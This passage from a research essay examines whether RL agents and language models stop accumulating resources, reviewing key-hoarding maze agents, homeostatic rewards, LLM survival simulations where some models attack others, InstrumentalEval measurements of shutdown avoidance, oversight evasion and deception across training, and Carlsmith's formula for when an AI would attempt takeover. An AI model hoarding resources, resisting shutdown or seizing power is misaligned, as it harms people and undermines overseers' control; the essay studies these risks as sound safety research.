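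The maze agent also differs from Omohundro's chess robot, which gathers money only as a means. A good planner whose only goal was to open chests would have left the spare keys alone. The maze agent seems to have come to pursue keys for their own sake, more like a person who hoards old newspapers.

### How often excess has to be costly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the game to test how much experience of surplus keys would stop agents from prioritizing keys over chests. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of these key-rich mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With standard training, the agents kept prioritizing keys unless about 10 percent of the mazes were key-rich. In another game, in which a mouse had to learn to look for cheese instead of the dish it usually came on, about 1 percent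 was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training the agent more on the mazes where its estimated regret is highest. Regret is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent achieved. An agent that wastes time on keys should have high regret in key-rich mazes, so it should train on more of them. The researchers prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation across the whole range of mazes it can draw on.

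In practice, the method depended on knowing the best possible reward. When a separate program calculated it exactly, the most advanced version succeeded even if only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes was key-rich. When the method had to estimate it from the highest score the agent had reached in a maze, the same version did worse than standard training. Chests were so scarce in the key-rich mazes that the agent rarely got a high score by luck, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible reward.

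Longer training games can have the same effect as more varied mazes. The shield-collecting system that Bales and colleagues describe comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. They trained other systems on games of 100 steps, which included periods after the monsters were gone. In 200-step tests, these other systems picked up shields after the monsters were gone about as often as a system that moved at random.

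When training leaves a choice open, what the agent does may not be random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again on a different object. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. No agent had learned to choose between objects, but their choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored each object based on an agent's other choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would usually reach first in about 90 percent of new pairs.

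Preferences from the first round of training also survived the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer earned any reward. If the same is true of quantities, an agent that learns early to gather all it can might keep doing so after later training, and one that learns restraint early might keep that too. The experiment didn't test this, because it recorded only what the agents chose and gave them nothing to accumulate.

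### The agent that learned to spare trees

Shah and colleagues also trained an agent that learned to hold back. It lived on a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees and earned 1 for each tree it felled. If n trees were standing, the chance of a new one growing at each step was

max(0.000001, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11)

A new tree took an average of 3.5 steps to appear when nine were standing, about 12 when one was, and about a million when none were. The researchers never reset the grid, so the agent's effects on the forest persisted.

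At first the agent moved at random and rarely felled anything. As it improved, its reward rose, and it began to fell trees even when only a few were left. It was learning on 256 copies of the grid at once and soon cleared most of them. Its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Then it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forests recovered. By the end of training it felled trees readily when seven or more were standing and spared them when there were fewer.

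The agent learned restraint without an explicit penalty for felling too many trees, because each tree it took when few were left meant fewer to fell later. It also had no evolved scruples and no human example, so gradient descent can produce restraint without either.

However, the agent was not satiated. It earned as much reward for the seventh tree as for the first, and it earned far more in total by sparing trees than by clearing the grid. Its training favoured a sustainable rate of felling but put no limit on the total, so this kind of restraint is compatible with seeking ever more forest.

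The agent also held back when restraint no longer served a purpose. To measure how readily it felled trees, Shah and colleagues put it in test forests where every felled tree grew back at once. Felling did no harm there, but when there were six trees or fewer, the agent still felled them no faster than an agent moving at random. It seems to have learned a rule about how many trees to leave and applied it even where it no longer made sense. The shield collector seems to have collected too much for the same reason, by following a learned rule where it no longer applied.

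Restraint of this kind requires patience. Suppose one tree is left. The agent can fell it for a reward of 1, or it can leave it standing and fell each new tree as it appears, which brings in about 0.087 per step. The second plan is worth

0.087 × γ / (1 − γ)

This comes to about 8.6 if γ is 0.99, but only 0.78 if γ is 0.9, so a less patient agent does better by felling the last tree than by following this plan. A short time horizon would therefore remove the reason to hold back here, whereas Grace suggested that short horizons could keep AI systems from accumulating.

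The agent also needed the forest to grow back to learn from its mistake. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the lowest chance of regrowth to zero instead of one in a million. The agent cleared the forest and nothing grew back, so it never learned to leave some trees standing.

### Whether simple systems can tell us much

Thorstad discusses the keys and the trees, and objects that many such examples "rely crucially on the use of very simple systems". He accepts that a simple agent trained on a game might come to value keys for their own sake, but thinks this is much less likely in a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it collect keys without opening chests, it replied that the game rewards opening chests, so hoarding keys would be counterproductive.

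He is probably right that a more capable system would not hoard useless keys. But a system that could work out what a surplus is for could also tell when a surplus is useful. If a second data centre would let it achieve more, understanding its goal better would give it no reason to refuse it. Greater capability would correct the maze agent's mistake without limiting the accumulation that instrumental convergence predicts.

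A model that can explain a mistake may still make a small version of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed but the key left in place, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key.

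In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. If the key had no effect on the model's choice of path, the model would pick it up about half the time, but it did so in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs when the grid had a key and 76 percent when it didn't, though with about 100 pairs of runs that difference could easily be chance.

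These results partly support Thorstad. Without the door, about 97 percent of the model's moves were correct, and picking up one spare key is far from hoarding. But the results also show that we can't assume a language model will ignore a useless object just because another model can explain why it should. The model may have gone for keys by mistake because it had learned from people's writing about games that keys usually matter.

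The evidence supports Thorstad's expectation that broader training will make such errors rarer, provided the training includes situations where excess is costly. Langosco and colleagues' 100,000 training mazes differed in many ways, but none had too many keys, and the variety did not help. Developers can easily give a system tasks in which it loses reward by wasting money or computing time. Letting a system take too much power over people and then training it on the consequences would be much harder, and some of those consequences might be permanent, like the loss of the forest that couldn't grow back.

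His account of the tree experiment leaves out the result that most helps his argument. The agent cleared the same forests it was learning in, and with more training it corrected the mistake, much as he would predict. He says instead that it learned to fell trees quickly where they were plentiful and then destroyed forests in new environments. The tree harvester was also a very simple system, so anyone who dismisses the key collector as too simple should be equally cautious about the tree harvester's restraint.

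### A reward that falls after enough

Engineers can also write a stopping point into the reward function. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, did this to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies in balance. Their simulated agent has internal quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as water and temperature, and each has a set point h*. The agent's drive D measures how far it is from its set points:

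D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how quickly drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the agent regulates only water, its set point is 10 units, n is 4 and m is 2. Drive is then the square of the distance from 10. If the agent starts at zero, the first unit of water reduces drive from 100 to 81 and earns a reward of 19. The second earns 17, and the tenth earns 1. The eleventh would raise drive from 0 to 1, so its reward is −1. The agent therefore learns to stop at ten even if water takes no effort to get or drink. The negative reward gives it a reason to refuse an eleventh unit rather than be indifferent to it, as a merely satiated agent would be.

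The set point restrains the agent only if the agent discounts future rewards. If γ were 1, rewards and penalties along the way would cancel out, and the total would depend only on where the agent started and finished. It could drink far too much and later return to 10 without reducing its total reward. With γ at 0.9, going one unit over and coming straight back earns −1 + 0.9, or −0.1, so staying at the set point is better. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also minimizes deviations from the set point.

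In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point, without knowing which direction was better, and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, it stayed within 40 units of the set point. In another, 100,000 agents took 1,500 steps each, and their average position settled at the set point. These agents learned simple estimates of each action's value, without a neural network. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines the same kind of reward with deep learning.

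A set point can still fail to stop an agent that misjudges what it consumes. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food partly by its taste, and seek out saccharin because it tastes as if it would meet a need. In the example above, suppose a drink tastes like one unit of water but supplies none. The agent stays at zero, expects a reward of 19 from the next drink and, like the children who lack working leptin, has no reason to stop.

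Limiting how much of something an agent seeks also doesn't limit what it does to secure it. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learned to start warming itself when a cue signaled that an injection of alcohol would soon lower its temperature. An agent that can prepare for cold might also learn to prepare for drought by filling tanks or taking control of a river. Its set point would limit how much water it drank but not how much it stored. An engineer would have to limit the reserves separately or penalize the agent for building them.

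### What trained agents do to the two readings

The tree harvester and the set-point agents show that restraint doesn't have to come from natural selection. This refutes only an extreme version of the contingency reading. Byrnes, for example, thinks that programmers would have to put restraint into an AI system deliberately, and Keramati and Gutkin did that. The tree harvester fits his view less well, because nobody designed its limit, but its restraint still depended on an environment in which harvesting too much reduced its reward.

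The view that capable agents stop at enough by default fits the evidence less well. Agents with similar networks and the same reward for opening chests behaved differently depending on how many of their training mazes had spare keys. Their restraint depended on their training conditions, much as the winter fat of great tits seems to depend on the number of hawks. If skill at the task were enough to produce restraint, the agents trained without spare keys should have shown it too.

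This evidence should move us only a little, because a defender of the default reading can fairly say that these agents were poor planners. For example, if the chance of seeing an agent collect useless keys was 80 percent under the contingency reading and 50 percent under the default reading, the result would raise the probability of the contingency reading from 50 to about 62 percent. None of these experiments was the sharpest test either, because training always favoured one answer. In the maze, every key led to a reward during training. In the forest, overharvesting lowered the reward, and Keramati and Gutkin wrote the limit into the reward function.

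## Language models, which learned from people first

Language models plan far better than an agent that collects keys in a maze, so testing them partly answers the objection that agents trained from scratch were too simple. But language models may have learned their restraint or greed from human writing, a problem those simpler agents did not have.

### Two kinds of training in one model

In the first stage, gradient descent lowers the error

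L = −ln p(next fragment | text so far)

The model's average error is smallest when its probabilities match how often people write each continuation. If nine in ten characters in a certain kind of story decide they have enough money, the model minimizes its average error by giving that continuation a probability of 0.9, regardless of what more money could have achieved.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores results. One common form also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. If the model is choosing between stopping and taking more, the best balance between reward and penalty is

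new odds of taking more = old odds × exp(d / β)

Here d is the extra reward the model earns by taking more instead of stopping, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model learned from people to take more 10 percent of the time. If both choices earn the same reward, d is zero and the figure stays at 10 percent. It rises to 23 percent if d equals β, and to 69 percent if d is three times β. Restraint learned from people can therefore persist through a lot of reinforcement learning that doesn't reward taking more.

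The formula treats each choice separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for many tasks. Training it to solve mathematics problems could change how it behaves with money. The two readings differ mainly on whether copied restraint would survive such changes. It should survive on the default reading, but eventually fade on the contingency reading.

### Keeping a quantity at the right level

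In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can stop at enough when enough is clearly defined. They gave two small models several text-based tasks and ran each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model read the current state and the reward for its last action, then replied with a number. The rewards were only text and did not change the model's parameters.

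In the simplest task, each model controlled an agent that could eat unlimited potatoes without effort. Eating raised an internal level, which also moved at random, and the reward fell if the level strayed too far from a target in either direction. Both models largely succeeded, and neither effort nor an outside limit made them stop eating. They could use a set point described only in text, whereas the set-point agents in the previous section had to learn theirs through many rewards.

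The models did much worse when they had to manage two independent levels. They often started well, then consumed far too much of one resource, although the rewards reported to them showed that the excess was harmful. One model increased its consumption at every step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other level and let it drift. Some runs went well to the end, but models that went wrong usually didn't recover.

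So the models took more than they needed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare them to runaway optimisers, and argue that the models were not just becoming incoherent, because the failures followed a pattern. They think the models may only appear to be bounded. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a blog post about the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, suggests that a confused model may fall back on maximising one thing, as reinforcement learning systems tend to do by default.

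They also suggest a simpler explanation, which they call self-imitation drift. A language model continues patterns, and its own recent actions are part of the text it continues. If it has just answered 3, 4 and 5, the obvious next number is 6, whatever the agent's body needs.

Self-imitation explains the results better than a drive to consume as much as possible. A model with that drive should have overeaten when it had one free resource, but both models mostly got that task right and failed when they had two things to keep track of. Lack of room for the instructions doesn't explain the failures either, because the text was still far from the maximum length the models could process. Researchers could test self-imitation by removing the record of past actions and showing the model only its current levels. If it then stopped overeating, the record was probably the cause.

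Vending-Bench, which Pihlakas and colleagues cite, also points to confusion. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, often because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The collapses had no clear connection to when the model's context window (the text it can use at one time) filled up. Forgetting an order is not a sign of greed, so a model can fail at a long task without any particular desire to accumulate.

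More reinforcement learning might even reduce such failures. Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that language models tend to favour frequently repeated actions and often fail to act on what they know. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and act more often on what they knew. If it did the same for the potato eaters, it would improve their restraint, whereas on the contingency reading, such training should weaken it. But this would only correct a mistake, as with the maze agent's spare keys.

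*BioBlue* includes two other tasks. In one, potatoes grew back faster if the model left more of them in the ground. One model harvested too little and the other too much, though the latter never cleared the whole field. In the second task, the model could gather up to ten units per step and divide them between two resources, each of which became less valuable as its total grew. Both models often put everything into one resource.

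Suppose x units of a resource are worth ln(1 + x). Over 100 steps, 1,000 units would be worth about 12.4 if the model divided them evenly between the two resources, but only 6.9 if it gathered just one. The models did much better after Pihlakas and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt saying that balance was beneficial, so the prompt's wording explains part of the failure. It was also a failure to balance rather than to stop, because more of both resources was always better and the limit on each step capped the total.

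Pihlakas and colleagues prefer to study individual runs instead of averages, because each run goes wrong at a different step and averaging hides the pattern. This is a good way to find out how a model fails, but learning how common the failure is would require many more runs, using current models.

### A simulated world with scarce energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave eight language models more freedom by testing them as agents on a 30-by-30 grid scattered with sources of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while each source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, kill others and take their energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The basic prompt described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

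When energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit of 60, agents run by GPT-4.1-mini settled in the rich areas and mostly stayed there, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring. Masumori and Ikegami describe the settled agents as satisficing, or accepting something good enough. The GPT-4o agents were not necessarily hoarding, because moving uses energy and they may have had some other reason to explore. In a separate simulation, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced soon after they were able to, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first.

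In one example from the study, an agent's notes made it seem much greedier than it was. The agent had 343 units of energy, enough to stand still for more than 300 steps, and could see ten energy sources nearby. It chose to stay where it was, but wrote in its notes that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation". Its notes from the previous three steps repeated nearly the same sentences, so this may have been another case of a model continuing its own text.

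Masumori and Ikegami also put two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy, and gave them no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50 percent. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 percent of trials.

We can learn little from the attacks about whether the models would stop once they had enough, because neither agent had enough to survive. The Claude models' restraint was closer to moral reluctance than to being satisfied with what they had.

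Wording also seemed to matter. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder words made little difference in preliminary tests.

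Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned to value survival from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. If they are right, the attacks are copied behaviour and don't support either reading. The models also did not always put survival first. When told to fetch treasure, GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial if the route was safe, but in only a third of trials if it had to cross lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it every time on both routes.

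Later work has looked inside the model for the source of such behaviour. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a language model that managed a company's financial files while facing a threat to its survival. The researchers link its risky behaviour to a self-preservation trait, which they represent as a direction in the model's internal activity. They suggest this direction could help developers detect and reduce the behaviour. A similar measure of a model's desire for resources might distinguish a model that wants more from one that has lost track of how much it has.

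### One model at sixteen stages of training

None of these experiments varies the amount of reinforcement learning while keeping the model the same. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) comes closer. It tests OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved during training. They trained the model first on human text and example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

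Alparslan and colleagues gave each of 16 saved copies the same 76 scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, such as avoiding shutdown or escaping oversight. Responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
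| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 100 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| Step 1050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose mostly during preference training, before reinforcement learning began, though Alparslan and colleagues emphasise a rise early in reinforcement learning and the fall that followed. During reinforcement learning, the rate stayed between about 34 and 41 percent until step 450, apart from the single high reading at step 200, which could easily be noise. The later fall is clearer. Between the first copy and the final one, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and three changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time.

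A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family as the 7-billion-parameter one showed a similar decline, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent. So in these two models, reinforcement learning did not produce the ruthlessness that the contingency reading predicts in the long run.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the type of training may explain this. A program that checks mathematics answers gives no reward for acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, and training may focus the model on the kinds of reasoning that solve such problems. In the formula above, d would be close to zero for choices about money or shutdown. Training an agent by reinforcement learning to run a company for months would be a harder test, because money and influence would often help it earn its reward.

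The scores are also uncertain. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of the same responses matched GPT-4o's 69 percent of the time on average, but only 55 percent of the time at step 200, close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The length limit could also have affected the scores, because Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens and reasoning models often produce long reasoning before they answer. If the later copies produced longer reasoning, some of their responses may have been cut off before they reached an instrumental plan.

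The result should still count slightly in favour of the default reading. Suppose the chance of seeing no lasting rise was 80 percent under the default reading and 60 percent under the contingency reading, since copied restraint could survive for a while under that reading too. Someone who began at even odds would then give the default reading a 57 percent chance of being right.

### What one added instruction can do

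InstrumentalEval may also measure a model's ability to follow instructions more than its tendencies. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran the same scenarios on Qwen3, another family of open models, and added one of two short passages to each prompt. One told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

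The 30-billion-parameter Instruct model, trained to follow users' requests, gave instrumental responses 82 percent of the time with one passage and 3 percent with the other. The Thinking model, trained to reason at length, gave them 73 and 4 percent of the time. The Base model was trained only to predict text, and its rate fell less, from 60 to 25 percent.

Training after the first stage seems to have made the models more responsive to what the prompt asked for, rather than more or less ruthless overall. The Instruct and Thinking models gave more instrumental responses than the Base model under one passage and fewer under the other. Hoscilowicz also found that larger Instruct and Thinking models gave fewer instrumental responses than smaller ones when told to hold back, but the differences were only a few percentage points, and he warns against reading much into changes of that size.

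Human restraint is harder to switch off. If one sentence could make a person with enough money try to take over a country, we would doubt that the person was satisfied. Models whose behavior shifts by 79 percentage points when instructed may have neither a settled limit nor a settled drive to take more. How much they take would then depend largely on their instructions.

Alparslan and colleagues tested a different wording effect by labelling each scenario for whether its language sounded harmful, whether it served a social good and whether it presented humans as obstacles. These features explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores. The decline during training also remained after they removed the pattern associated with harmful wording. So differences among the original scenarios probably don't explain the decline, although an explicit instruction can override it.

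### Breaking rules and taking too much

The benchmark also doesn't measure accumulation directly, which is a more basic limitation. Its six categories are evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Hacking and copying might help a model obtain resources, but no category measures how much it gathers or whether it stops.

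A model can break a rule without accumulating anything. For example, a model that can't fix a program honestly might gain access to a file it was not allowed to open, then leave everything else alone once it has the answer. A trading program that reinvests all its profits forever is an example of unlimited accumulation, even if it obeys every law. Developers have reason to worry about both.

Rule-breaking is evidence about a model's scruples and the outside limits on it. It is evidence about satiation only if we know what the model did after it had what it needed. An agent that gains access to one computer to finish a task and stops there behaves differently from one that then takes a thousand more as a reserve. Records of real incidents would therefore be most useful if investigators reported what agents did with surplus access, as well as how many rules they broke.

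The distinction also affects how we should interpret a drop in InstrumentalEval scores. A model could learn never to deceive anyone and still accept every resource people freely offered it, just as some people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey chose the largest prize.

### Restraint that need not be human

Scruples might be enough to make an AI system safe even if nothing ever satisfies it. Carlsmith argues something like this in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He was replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI systems to develop strange, inhuman drives and take over the world in pursuit of them.

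Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, but he thinks learning from human text makes this less certain. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care directly about leaving more copies of their genes, because they had no such concept. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so later training can use them. He admits that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks people who count every case of strange behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to align should also count the many cases in which models behave well in new situations.

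His main argument doesn't depend on AI systems being like people. If an AI system were going to run the world according to its own long-term goals, small faults in those goals could be disastrous. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves more room for error. Image-recognition systems, for example, make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. Likewise, an AI system that is unlike people needs to refuse dangerous actions only in the situations it actually encounters.

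Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI system would try to seize power, and we can combine them in a rough formula. The system tries if

p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S

Here p is the system's chance of success, A is the value it places on the power it would gain, F is how bad failure would be for it, I is its aversion to the methods, and S is the value of its best permitted option. Let A be 10, F be 20, I be 3 and S be 5. With a 90 percent chance of success, trying is worth 4 to the system, which is less than S, so it follows its instructions. With a 99 percent chance, trying is worth 6.7, so it tries. But if its aversion to the methods were 6, it would not try even if it were certain to succeed.

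Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares here. He thinks even an insatiable drive gives a system only some reason to take over, which may not be enough. In his view, their conclusion assumes that takeover would have almost no downside for the system. He hopes systems of intermediate ability will help people make later ones safe. Developers may be able to train these systems to be strongly averse to takeover and also keep their chance of succeeding at it low.

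The aversion he has in mind applies to actions, not to their results. An agent that wanted to minimise lying might tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow, but an agent with a rule against lying would refuse, even if it expected to tell five lies later as a consequence. Similarly, he wants an AI system to follow its instructions now, even if that leads people to shut it down and it follows no more instructions.

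Carlsmith recognises that companies will want some systems to pursue long-term results, and that this makes any rule harder to rely on. A system that will not lie may find a way to gain power without lying. If very many routes to power are open, blocking a few achieves little. Strange motives also make a system's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to refuse power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

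If Carlsmith is right, AI systems need not be ruthless even if the contingency reading is true, because developers could train another kind of restraint into them. But this restraint would not necessarily make the systems stop at enough. A system that perfectly followed an instruction to make as much money as the law allowed would keep making money unless people set a limit on the amount.

### The comparison that would tell us most

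The most useful experiment would take a model trained only on text and give identical copies of it different amounts of reinforcement learning. OLMo's saved copies come close to providing this comparison, but the earliest one that Alparslan and colleagues tested had already been trained on example answers, and they scored what the model wrote instead of measuring what it gathered.

A model trained only on text often gives unusable replies, so every copy would need the same small amount of training in following instructions. After that, one copy would get no reinforcement learning, another a little, and others much more. The tasks would require some resource, such as computing time or money, but a surplus would not affect the reward.

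They would then give each copy a new task and let it take as much of the resource as it liked. Taking more would require no effort, break no rule and carry no penalty. In half of the tests, a surplus would be useless, to test for the kind of mistake the key collector made. In the other half, every extra unit would slightly improve the chance of success, which is the situation instrumental convergence describes. Short tasks would help rule out the drift that Pihlakas and Kuriakose observed, and varying the wording of each prompt would show how much it matters.

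The number of scenarios also matters. With 76, the confidence interval for OLMo's earliest copy was about 20 percentage points wide, and halving that width would take about 300 scenarios. If copies with more reinforcement learning took steadily larger amounts when a surplus was useful, that would strongly support the contingency reading. If the amounts stayed level even after very heavy training, that would support the default reading, but less strongly, because restraint learned from people might have lasted through the training.
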